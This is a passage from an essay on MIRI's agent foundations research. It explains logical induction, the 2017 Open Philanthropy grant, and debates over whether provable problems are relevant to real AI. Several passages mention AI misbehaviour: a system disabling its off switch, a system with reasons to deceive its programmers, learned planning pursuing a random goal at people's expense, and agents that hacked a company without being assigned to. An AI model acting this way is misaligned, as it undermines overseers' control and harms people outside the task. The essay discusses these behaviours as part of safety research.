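During the 2016 review, MIRI showed its best recent result only to Dewey and Christiano. It released the result that September as *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor. The paper describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone can prove or refute them. A year later, one expert's praise for the paper helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI 7.5 times as much money as before.

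### Probabilities as prices

Philosophers and computer scientists had proposed many properties that good reasoning about unproved mathematics should have. The five researchers listed seventeen, and no program can have all of them. They designed their method to have only two: a computer can carry it out, and nobody can reliably make money by betting against it. These two turned out to imply ten of the others.

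The betting test goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. They argued that people whose probabilities break the usual rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that you don't can also take your money this way, so only someone who knows every consequence of their beliefs would pass. MIRI's researchers made the test easier by allowing only fast programs as bookmakers.

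"Logical Induction" describes a hypothetical market that posts a price between $0 and $1 each day for every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain everything with a proof of at most *n* characters.

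A trader is a program that orders shares each day at the posted prices and can sell shares it doesn't own. It must work out its order for day *n* in a number of steps polynomial in *n*. The order can depend on that day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make a trader switch from buying a whole share to selling one.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day exploits this market, because it has risked at most $5 by day 10 and makes a guaranteed 50 cents a day afterward.

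The definition also has to cover shares in statements that nobody ever proves or refutes. Each day, the trader's cash and shares have a value under every way of labeling statements true or false that fits what has been proved so far and the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all labelings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it more simply as a market in which no such trader with "finite risk tolerance" can earn unlimited profits.

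Under this definition, a trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, but can never determine which. A trader that bought ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10.

### How a trader punishes a wrong price for pi

One example is a list of statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", about digits so far out that no trader could compute the *n*th one by day *n*. If there is no quick way to predict these digits, about one statement in ten will be true, and a share in each should cost about 10 cents.

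Suppose the price keeps returning to 5 cents. A trader can buy one share at that price, wait until the theorem prover settles the statement, and then buy another. After a thousand purchases it has spent $50 and collected about $100. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so its losses are limited while its profits keep growing. If the price keeps returning to 15 cents instead, a trader can sell shares in the same way, taking in $150 per thousand and paying out about $100.

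Neither trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its price for the *n*th statement on day *n* must approach 10 cents. The theorem assumes that the digits look random to every test a trader could carry out, including tests that use the market's own prices. The trader may have to wait an astronomically long time between purchases. Such waits wouldn't prevent exploitation, because its definition sets no deadline, but the price could be wrong for just as long.

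### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

MIRI's algorithm builds such a market by combining all the traders into one and then choosing prices that this combined trader can't beat. On day *n*, it:

1. takes the first *n* traders from a list that contains every polynomial-time trader
2. makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could take a copy's losses past its budget
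3. adds up all the orders, giving the copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*)
4. searches for prices at which the combined order can't make more than 1/2^*n* dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

A program can produce the list in step 1 by going through every pairing of a trading program with a polynomial time limit and cutting off any program that exceeds its limit. The weights in step 3 keep the combined trader's total losses to at most $2, even as it includes more traders with larger budgets.

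Step 4 works because orders change continuously with prices. Suppose there is only one statement and two traders with equal weight. At a price of *p* dollars, one orders 0.9 − *p* shares and the other orders 0.3 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. At 60 cents the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so the combined order is zero. One of them will profit at the other's expense and have more money to bet with later.

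When there are many statements, the algorithm has to price them all at once. A rule can raise the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't make money. The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

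The combined trader can make at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, which adds up to less than $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits and lose at most $2 on the rest. It would then make more than $1, which is impossible, so no trader exploits the market.

The continuity requirement also lets the algorithm handle paradoxes, such as the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would satisfy them. When orders change gradually, some price always works, and for statements like this one it approaches 50 cents over time.

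### What follows from the criterion

Most of the paper's theorems have the same kind of proof: if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit the fault.

The price of each statement eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, making 20 cents each time. The final prices are also consistent with logic, so theorems end up at $1 and refutable statements at $0. Statements that can be neither proved nor refuted end up strictly in between. If the price of one of these fell toward zero, a trader could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1.

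As with inductive coherence, a reasoner that meets the criterion learns to assign high probabilities to the theorems on any list that a fast program can write out, before those theorems are proved. The five researchers compared this to G. H. Hardy's trust in his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan's formulas were very hard to prove but kept turning out to be right, so after checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one.

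Logical inductors are also well calibrated. About 80 percent of the statements priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that the percentage settles down. It might not settle if the statements come in longer and longer runs that each depend on whether a single unpredictable digit is even, like the coin flips in *Asymptotic Convergence*. Even then, a logical inductor comes to price each statement at about 50 cents.

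Finally, a logical inductor learns to treat its later probabilities as reliable. Roughly speaking, if it is given the assumption that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95 percent, it assigns that statement at least 95 percent now, even if its current probability without that assumption is low. Paradoxical statements are an exception. Given the statement "my later probability for this will be below 50 percent" and the assumption that the later probability will be 50 percent or more, it assigns a probability near zero, which is correct.

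### How it joined the two earlier papers

MIRI credited Garrabrant with developing logical induction by combining the aims of the two earlier papers, which had seemed hard to achieve together. EvOp, the algorithm in *Asymptotic Convergence*, consulted experts that each made predictions, so an expert that knew only that two statements couldn't both be true couldn't contribute. A trader can use this kind of knowledge without predicting anything. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, the trader buys both for 90 cents and is sure to get $1 back. One trader can correct prices that don't add up while another corrects the price of a statement that a given digit of pi is 7, and neither needs information about the other's strategy.

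Logical induction therefore addresses the complaint that each of the earlier papers lacked what the other had. Every logical inductor is inductively coherent, and the new criterion is much stronger than inductive coherence. It also provides a definition missing from *Asymptotic Convergence*, of mathematical facts that look random to a reasoner with limited computing power. The new paper has plenty of natural examples, which one reviewer had asked for.

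The result also bears on the dispute over self-checking proof systems, though not entirely in MIRI's favor. Soares had agreed with an advisor that good probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't run into the problems that Gödel's theorem causes for proofs, and logical induction is a precise example. A logical inductor for arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no contradiction in arithmetic has a proof shorter than some enormous length, and the length can grow as fast as any program can make it. It never becomes certain that there is no contradiction at all. This is an advance in understanding how a reasoner can trust itself, although it doesn't help a program that accepts only proofs. It also supports the advisor's view that practical systems could avoid the obstacle.

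### What it left unanswered

The objections about speed and limits still stand. The five researchers wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and called their running time "abysmal". They didn't calculate the running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices.

The guarantees are still asymptotic, and no program can compute when they start to hold, for much the same reason as with inductive coherence. Anyone with such a program could decide which statements of arithmetic have proofs, which is impossible.

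A market can also meet the criterion despite bad prices on a finite number of days. The paper gives the example of a market that sets every price to zero on day 23 and is still a logical inductor. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had written, in a passage that Soares quoted, "I want to know if a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not." Meeting the criterion doesn't establish that. The advisor had also said that a well-calibrated system could be safe. MIRI proved calibration, but only in the long run, and a system that acts in the world has to be calibrated when it acts.

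There is also no way to focus a logical inductor's computation on a particular question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The paper also doesn't guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. MIRI thought an agent needed such answers to compare actions it won't take.

MIRI suggested a use in AI safety. A system trying to learn what a person wants from what they do shouldn't conclude from a losing chess move that the person wanted to lose. A model of a reasoner who doesn't see every consequence of their beliefs might help it avoid that mistake. The five researchers also proposed a practical experiment, with a small set of fast traders, a narrow subject and approximate prices, but left it as an open question. Dewey doubted that useful properties would survive this kind of approximation, and the experiment would have tested this directly.

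Logical induction is much stronger evidence of MIRI's ability than of its research's relevance. The researchers solved a problem they had stated in advance, and their criterion is unlikely to be arbitrary because it is simple and has so many consequences. But neither point makes the result much more applicable to neural networks.

### The $3.75 million grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support for MIRI, sooner than it had expected to. It gave two main reasons.

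The first was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the machine learning community in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

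The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had become less concerned about how a large grant to MIRI would be interpreted. In 2016 it had made few grants related to AI risk, and it worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It had since made several others. Some of the increase might therefore have happened even if nobody's opinion of HRAD had changed.

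Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on "the balance of our technical advisors' opinions and arguments". But the new review made it more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other AI safety work. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant to a laboratory because of one such review, but in MIRI's case it also considered the reasons for the first grant, including MIRI's history of work on the subject and unusual perspective.

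The grant was $1.25 million a year, a little less than the yearly amount Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the annual amount was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, so that the organization wouldn't depend too heavily on it.

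The larger grant only partly conflicts with what Dewey had written three months earlier, when he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. MIRI's budget had been about $2 million a year in 2016, and the new estimate implied about $2.5 million, so most of the grant would support work at the existing scale. MIRI could also spend the money on things other than HRAD. Dewey had wanted to support some HRAD because he gave it a 10 percent chance of significantly helping, which is similar to a "nontrivial chance" of great value. But Open Philanthropy also said it was open to giving more if MIRI could use it well and find matching support, which is harder to reconcile with his view.

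### How much should one favorable expert count?

The new evidence was a respected outsider's high opinion of logical induction. Open Philanthropy already knew about the result, and Dewey published his doubts ten months after the paper came out.

One of Dewey's arguments against HRAD was that so few AI researchers strongly supported it, but now an outstanding one was enthusiastic about its main result. The reviewer also came from machine learning, the field whose outlook Dai suspected of biasing the advisors against MIRI, so this praise is more informative than the same praise from someone who already shared MIRI's approach.

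But a funder that keeps asking experts will eventually find one who is impressed. If one favorable review doubles the odds that the work is good, as in the earlier example of the HOL paper, each unfavorable one lowers them by about 11 percent. Nine unfavorable reviews and one favorable one would together lower the odds by about 30 percent. The favorable review should still raise a funder's opinion, as long as the funder has already counted the others. Open Philanthropy seems to have done this, since it started out skeptical and remained so.

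If the review doubled the odds behind Dewey's 10 percent, it would rise to about 18 percent. The increase should probably be smaller, because an expert can admire a theorem without thinking it will make AI safer. The review was much better evidence of the work's quality than of its relevance, which was Dewey's main doubt.

One expert's enthusiasm should count for more in deciding whether to continue a neglected line of research than in deciding whether that research is the best available. To justify continuing, a funder needs to know that the work has substance, and a capable outsider who has studied it can provide good evidence of that. The review therefore gave Open Philanthropy a reasonable ground for continuing to fund MIRI, but a weak one for at least tripling the size of its AI safety bet.

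Open Philanthropy could have made the 2017 review more useful to others by publishing the reviewer's reasons, as it had in 2016, when readers could compare the reviewers' reasons with Soares's replies. The 2017 announcement described the new reviewer's standing in some detail but gave none of the reasons, so other donors could rely only on the reviewer's reputation.

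## Does choosing problems because they can be proved pick the wrong problems?

The reviewers kept finding strong assumptions in MIRI's papers, such as unlimited computing power or an expert whose predictions are already optimal. Those assumptions made the theorems possible, but they also raise a doubt about the whole program, because researchers who prefer problems they can state exactly and solve with proofs may choose ones that have little to do with real AI systems.

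### How MIRI chose its problems

MIRI was open about preferring problems it could start on right away. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein looked for topics that met four conditions:

- people could make progress on them immediately
- few others were working on them, and ordinary AI research might never solve them
- the results would help people make AI safe, rather than simply more capable
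- people could not safely leave the work to an AI system.

MIRI left out program verification, the use of proofs to show that software does what it should, because many researchers were already studying it. MIRI still called it absolutely crucial for very reliable programs. To explain the last condition, MIRI said that an automated engineer with poor eyesight could do good work on computer vision, but that it would be unsafe to ask a system with reasons to deceive its programmers to design a way to prevent deception.

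HRAD took up a large share of the agenda partly because, in 2014, it offered problems that people knew how to start on immediately. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that HRAD gave them the most questions they could work on at the time. They also called learning the right values vital, and didn't say that HRAD mattered most. They accepted that a more intuitive list of problems might put more emphasis on values or on constraining AI systems.

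Soares and Fallenstein also thought that a formal understanding of an AI system required designers to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. They thought that explaining why a system works would have to wait until someone had a practical design for smarter-than-human AI, so MIRI worked on defining the problem. Dewey's doubts were nearly all about the postponed work of explaining why a system works.

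Soares gave an equally practical reason for using formal logic. Mathematicians already had many methods for handling logical sentences, so giving such sentences probabilities was the easiest way to study a reasoner who is unsure what a program will do. He thought practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said MIRI would happily switch to better tools when it had them. MIRI admitted in the agenda that it was unclear how closely this setting matched the reasoning of a realistic agent.

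### Looking under the streetlight

In a 2025 comment on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025), an anonymous commenter wrote that on some days they were half tempted to believe that all alignment research not based on current AI methods was "streetlighting", because it relied on toy models that "assume away the burdensome real-world details". The term refers to an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the dark and searches for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

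Applied to HRAD, the argument runs as follows.

1. MIRI keeps a problem only if people can state it exactly and make progress on it now.
2. To get a problem into that form, they usually have to assume away many features of real systems.
3. Those features are much of what makes real systems hard to align.
4. So MIRI's problems leave out the difficulty that matters, and solving them won't help much.

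Nobody in the exchange really disputed that exact results need simplifying assumptions. MIRI could object to the first step of the argument, since it said it found its problems by asking what people couldn't do even with unlimited computing power. But it then kept only the problems it could work on, which has the same effect as selecting for them at the start.

The main dispute was about step 3. MIRI believed that an important part of the difficulty would remain even without any practical limits, as with the diamond-making computer. Dewey and most of the advisors expected more of the difficulty to come from the details of the systems people build. MIRI could also reject the conclusion, because people may learn an idea in a simplified setting and then use it in a complicated one.

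This kind of filter does harm when it removes relevant problems at a higher rate than irrelevant ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 open problems are relevant to real systems. If researchers can make progress on half the relevant problems and half the others, they keep 50 problems, of which 10 are relevant, so the share is still 20 percent. But if they can make progress on 40 of the 80 irrelevant problems and only 2 of the 20 relevant ones, they keep 42 problems, of which only about 5 percent are relevant.

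In the bad case, the researchers should look for the 2 problems that are both relevant and tractable, since they can't yet work on the other 18 relevant ones. To find those 2, they need a way to recognize relevance. Preferring tractable problems is therefore reasonable if researchers also have a good test of relevance, but risky otherwise.

A commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a 2020 post by Issa Rice, described how one might choose problems. Mainstream AI researchers will finish some research anyway before they build human-level AI, and making it possible to align that AI would take some minimum amount of extra research. In the commenter's view, the best problems to work on today are those that people already know how to attack and that are most likely to be part of this minimum. The commenter thought one could choose HRAD on these grounds without expecting it to produce a complete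 theory of rationality.

Machine learning researchers have a similar bias, because they prefer problems where they can measure improvement. They had a strong reason to find the fault that double Q-learning corrects, because it lowered their systems' scores, but they have much less reason to look for a fault that raises scores. This supports having some people who choose problems differently, though it doesn't show that MIRI chose well.

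### How MIRI judged relevance

When MIRI's researchers noticed an obstacle they couldn't overcome even in principle, they investigated it to see what they could learn. Soares called this "tugging on loose threads" and thought the practice had led to many breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

Some loose threads lead nowhere. Soares wrote that choosing among them was very much a matter of mathematical intuition, and that such intuitions are really difficult to pass on. He thought this was one reason MIRI's conversations with Open Philanthropy had needed so much depth. Mathematicians do choose problems this way, but their intuition improves because they find out fairly soon whether a problem leads to interesting mathematics, while MIRI's researchers might wait decades to find out whether a problem mattered for a machine that nobody had built.

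He could put some of his reasons into words. He thought people could hardly make a smarter-than-human system safe without understanding its abstract reasoning, and that this understanding was often weakest where they lacked even a bare-bones theory. If classical probability theory hadn't existed, he said, MIRI would have been trying to develop that too. These are reasons to expect the problems to be relevant, but he also gave a reason based on how easy they were to study, which was that logical uncertainty had turned out to be surprisingly tractable.

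MIRI could reply to step 3 more directly with another of his concerns. Any sufficiently advanced AI system has an incentive to correct irrational habits in its reasoning, because they get in the way of its goals. For example, if a system is safe only because it never thinks of disabling its off switch, that blind spot may disappear as the system improves. If many of the messy details of real systems disappear in the same way, a theory that ignores them will describe advanced systems better than early ones.

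This is a good reason not to rely on a system's mistakes for safety, but it only partly supports HRAD, because a system can correct its worst errors and still be nothing like a logical inductor. Soares found it relatively plausible that self-modifying systems would end up conforming to a good formal theory of limited reasoning, but this wasn't one of his main concerns.

### Simple ideas and difficult proofs

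In the email that Open Philanthropy saw before the reviews, Yudkowsky separated the simple idea at the center of a theory from the difficult proofs about it. He expected only the simple idea to carry over to real AI systems. His example was Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, whose central idea takes a few sentences to explain. Pearl's diagrams have an arrow from each cause to its effects. To predict what will happen when someone sets a quantity by hand, you first erase the arrows that point to it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring one, because the hand has replaced air pressure as the cause of the reading. Pearl also proved many complicated theorems about these diagrams, but people can use the basic idea without knowing most of them.

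If Yudkowsky was right, a theorem's unrealistic assumptions matter less, because the theorem is only a way of finding or testing an idea.

He illustrated this kind of progress with the off switch. People begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Then they recognize the open problem of utility indifference, which is how to give a system goals that leave it no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Later they solve the problem for a system with unlimited computing power, and much later they find a solution that works with the machine learning methods then in use.

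Stuart Armstrong had proposed a way to make a system indifferent to being shut down. Roughly, if the system expects 100 points for carrying on and 20 for being shut down, its designers add 80 points for being shut down so that it has no preference. Yudkowsky wrote that the original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress. A student who had seen it would know that the problem existed and would avoid the more obvious mistakes. But this work belonged to the part of the agenda about correctable machines, not to HRAD.

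Yudkowsky distrusted difficult results, including MIRI's own, and took them as a sign of confusion. He thought people who compete to seem clever are drawn to problems where they can produce a difficult proof.

This makes the agenda harder to test. A funder can usually count a difficult proof in a researcher's favor, but if Yudkowsky was right, the reviewers' estimates of difficulty aren't evidence for or against the agenda. Nobody can check his prediction about simple cores until people have built a safe AI, and he warned that real gains in safety might take a long time.

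However, his view also suggests an earlier test. Yudkowsky thought that most of the benefit came from posing problems clearly enough for others to see they were open. If MIRI was doing this well, researchers elsewhere should have started working on its problems. Dewey observed that they had taken up the problems about human values and tolerance of errors, but had done much less on HRAD. By Yudkowsky's standard, HRAD was doing worse than the rest of MIRI's agenda.

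Soares hoped that MIRI's intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving its problems or failing to. But such a record mainly shows whether the problems were solvable and the researchers capable. MIRI solved the problem it had set itself in logical induction, and people still disagreed about whether anyone building an AI system would need the solution.

### Turing and the theories nobody remembers

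MIRI's favorite precedents included Alan Turing, Shannon and Pearl. Altair, who works on agent foundations, used Turing's example to explain why he reads mathematics books, thinks, and tries to formulate and prove theorems instead of running experiments. He argued that once people had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking anything in the physical world, and he hoped for something similar with agents. But he also wrote that researchers were still working out which mathematical objects were the right ones. They are most likely to pick the wrong problem at that stage.

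Altair described Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his theory to solve a pure mathematics problem posed by David Hilbert, and that others later found the theory convenient. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident in his version.

The correction helps MIRI in one way, because it shows that a theory can become enormously useful even if its inventor had no such use in mind. But it also makes Turing a poor example of choosing a mathematical problem for its future use, which is what MIRI was trying to do.

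The anonymous commenter in the same discussion thought that stories like these mislead people, because almost nobody hears about the far larger amount of elegant mathematics that never became useful. Another commenter, aysja, answered that people forget most experiments too, and listed important ideas that came largely from thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal.

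The critic replied that forgotten experiments are a sign of science working properly, because an experiment can show that an idea is wrong and people can then drop it. A researcher who runs no experiments can keep proving correct theorems about a useless model indefinitely. This seems to me the better argument about HRAD, because MIRI had no comparable way to discover that it had chosen a bad problem.

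Altair said the critic had exaggerated his position. He argued that doing no experiments isn't the same as ignoring reality, and said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic enough. He wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little more than three years he didn't have a theory to test, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

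### Two disagreements behind the argument

Soares thought most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the technical advisors' came from two disagreements he had named in his replies. The first was about how hard alignment is without a principled understanding of a system's reasoning, which both sides agreed people wouldn't have by default. The second was about how easily basic research can change which kind of powerful AI comes first.

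MIRI needed to be right both that alignment is very hard without principled understanding and that basic research can change what people build. If basic research can't change that, people will build a powerful and poorly understood system anyway, and a theory about some other kind of system will do little good. If alignment is fairly easy, HRAD is unnecessary.

MIRI also wanted to inspire new AI techniques that people could understand better, not just to develop theories that fit the machine learning of 2016. This affects which problems count as relevant, because a theorem with no use in existing systems might become useful in systems built with those new techniques.

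This was a lot to expect of a handful of researchers. Soares compared the change he had in mind to the move from expert systems to deep learning, but deep learning replaced expert systems largely because it performed better. MIRI deliberately favored research that would help with safety more than with capability, so its ideas were less likely to spread for that reason. According to Rice and Manheim, Wei Dai said one reason he stopped working on decision theory was the risk of speeding up AI.

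Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Asymptotic Convergence*, later explained MIRI's motivation in more detail after conversations with Cotton-Barratt and Soares. She distinguished reasoning that designers deliberately build into a system from reasoning that develops inside it in ways they don't understand. AlphaGo's designers understood its search through possible moves and its training by self-play, but not what the trained network was doing when it suggested a move.

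Taylor's version of the argument was roughly this:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be very good at planning.
2. By default, designers won't know how to build such good planning into a system deliberately.
3. So the planning will develop in a part of the system that they don't understand.
4. Planning that develops this way will probably come with a more or less random goal, which the system will pursue at people's expense.

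HRAD was an attempt to find the principles of good planning early enough for designers to build planning into a system deliberately. They would still have to give the system the right goal. Christiano worked on aligning systems whose planning developed where designers could not see it.

Soares added that he did not think designers had to understand good reasoning to produce it. He would have been noticeably less worried if they had to, because nobody could then build a powerful system without that understanding.

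This argument explains why someone might want a theory of planning, but not why they should study MIRI's problems in particular. Taylor acknowledged that nobody had yet argued clearly that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to study good planning. Someone could instead study how to train systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. She thought MIRI's choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly, much as Soares had said about loose threads.

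### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

One of those intuitions was that good reasoning has a fairly simple core. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named this kind of view "realism about rationality" in September 2018.

Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is also a useful concept, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for it, because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum. Ngo suspected it was more like fitness, in which case a short list of axioms would miss most of what matters.

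Abram Demski, who by then worked at MIRI, surprised some readers by agreeing that rationality was closer to fitness. He didn't think the case for MIRI's research depended much on the answer. Nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from scratch, but the theory of evolution explains a great deal about animals, and he thought a similar theory of reasoning would be worth having.

Demski mentioned kin selection as an example of a theory that builds on fitness. According to its best-known rule, a gene for helping full siblings can spread if the sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. For example, the gene can spread if a bird raises one fewer chick so that its sister can raise three more. Biologists can use this rule by counting chicks, without an equation that derives fitness from the bird's anatomy.

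Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was less convinced by the comparison. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer has to be very dependable before anyone can build on it. For example, a programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath. A theory with many exceptions can be useful for questions close to it, but the errors become too large when people build several layers on top. HRAD would have to help people understand machine learning, and that understanding would then have to help them understand powerful AI. Shah thought that anyone who wanted to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them, even if the general theory of fitness is fascinating.

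Demski answered that security experts don't need to predict everything a system will do. They look for an argument that relies on only a few very likely assumptions. He shared some of Shah's pessimism about whether a theory would arrive in time to affect real systems, but he was so pessimistic about making AI safe without one that he assumed in his work that one would arrive in time. This returned them to the first of Soares's disagreements, about how hard alignment is without principled understanding.

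Ngo later explained that he mainly objected to studying intelligence in its most extreme form. One animal can be fitter than another in a given place, but "perfect fitness" doesn't mean anything, and he thought the same might be true of perfect rationality. Demski partly agreed that agent foundations research may have overemphasized the limit. He saw logical induction as a move in the other direction, toward reasoners with limited computing power. That description of the reasoner is fair, but the guarantees MIRI proved about it still concern the limit.

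In 2025, Ngo wrote in the discussion of Altair's essay that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to realism about rationality.

### Four different cases for HRAD

Critics and supporters of HRAD were often arguing about different claims. Rice tried to clarify the disagreement in 2020 by describing three cases for the research, and Rice and Manheim added a more modest one in 2022.

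| Case | What HRAD would have to provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with safety | It may speed up AI more than it helps with safety |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of reasoning and agency, with or without an exact theory | An inexact theory may not help engineers, and other research also reduces confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI system | No such theory exists, or it would not help with real systems |
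| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same objections, but the theory has to do much more |

Three of the four cases for HRAD include the claims that it is the most important kind of safety research and that alignment is hopeless without it. The exception is the case for incidental utility. Someone can therefore think HRAD is worth funding, as Dewey did, and still reject everything MIRI's strongest supporters said about its priority.

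The case for precise specification requires a theory that works for at least one system, which its builders can choose to suit the theory, while the case for prediction requires a theory that works for every system, including neural networks that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the latter, although some critics seemed to think MIRI did. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, said he was working toward it.

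According to Rice and Manheim, MIRI's staff often argued for deconfusion, which doesn't require an exact theory. But the papers that reviewers saw in 2016 consisted almost entirely of exact definitions and proofs. One commenter on Rice's post, apparently Ngo, was very excited about becoming less confused but doubted that precise technical research was the way to do it. He would have preferred HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

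This is the best version of the worry about proofs, because someone can accept MIRI's aim and still doubt its method on these grounds. Another commenter thought that studying reasoning mathematically would probably also improve people's informal descriptions of it and show them where they had been using the wrong concepts.

Logical induction provides some support for that reply. Its central idea is that fast betting strategies can't exploit a good reasoner without limit. This idea is useful even to someone who never follows the proof, and a study of human psychology probably wouldn't have produced it. But it is only one success, and although it makes people less confused about ideal reasoners, it may not make them less confused about neural networks.

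### Correct, difficult and relevant

In their exchange, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often mixed up whether a result was correct, whether it was difficult, and whether it was relevant to real systems. People can settle correctness by checking the proof, and experts can roughly estimate difficulty, but neither is much evidence of relevance. Double Q-learning was a fairly simple idea that improved real systems, while the software for *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* took rare skills to write and had no clear use in a practical AI system.

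Open Philanthropy's graduate student comparison measured how much work the research represented, but donors argued over it as if it also measured the research's value. Some of MIRI's supporters made the opposite mistake when they treated the quality of logical induction as an answer to doubts about its usefulness.

The most direct evidence of the theory's relevance would be someone using it to make a successful prediction about a real system. Cole Wyeth, who wrote with Hutter about the problems with AIXI, offered an example in the 2025 discussion. Solomonoff designed his ideal predictor to guess what comes next in the output of randomly chosen programs. Wyeth had predicted that large language models would do this reasonably well without further training, and he reported that they apparently could.

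This is the right kind of evidence, and it involves one of the two theories that Dewey thought had never applied to real systems. But it isn't very strong, because someone who had never heard of Solomonoff might also expect a language model to continue patterns well. Wyeth called the connection very loose. A better test would use sequences for which the theory predicts a different kind of mistake from the one that ordinary experience with language models suggests.

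Researchers could also weaken a theorem's assumptions a little at a time and measure how much of the result still holds. The small practical market that MIRI had proposed for logical induction would be one such test. If the market gave better estimates than simpler methods after an hour of computing, the unrealistic assumptions would seem to be a convenience for the proof. If its advantages appeared only after an impossibly long time, the result would seem to depend on those assumptions.

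A failed test would be informative only if the researchers had agreed beforehand that it was fair. Otherwise they could always say that the theory isn't ready or that current AI systems are the wrong place to look. Altair wrote that existing models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand, although he also hopes to make predictions about current systems. Soares and Fallenstein accepted in 2014 that their work might be irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations was a much larger risk. Their argument is a good reason to start some kind of work early, but it supports every other approach to AI safety equally well.

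## Did later AI systems bear out the doubts?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's technical advisors agreed that the Agent Foundations agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Half of that period had passed by 2026. The advisors were describing a scenario rather than predicting it, but the world has since moved a long way toward it.

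### How far deep learning has come

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large language models. Developers train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, using gradient descent to adjust the network's internal numbers a little at a time. They then train it further with human feedback and rewards for getting results. They don't need a theory of how a good reasoner should think for any of these steps.

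These systems haven't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But agents built from them have devised better training methods for some known alignment problems than experienced researchers did, and have hacked another company without being assigned that task. According to *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's 2026 series of essays on the history of AI alignment, AI investment accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Deep learning seems more likely than not to meet the advisors' condition in the ten years left.

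Christiano had argued that people might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can generalize roughly as widely as people can, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic AGI". Ngo thinks later events have proved Christiano right, because developers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamental about intelligence. Ngo now works on agent foundations himself, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this.

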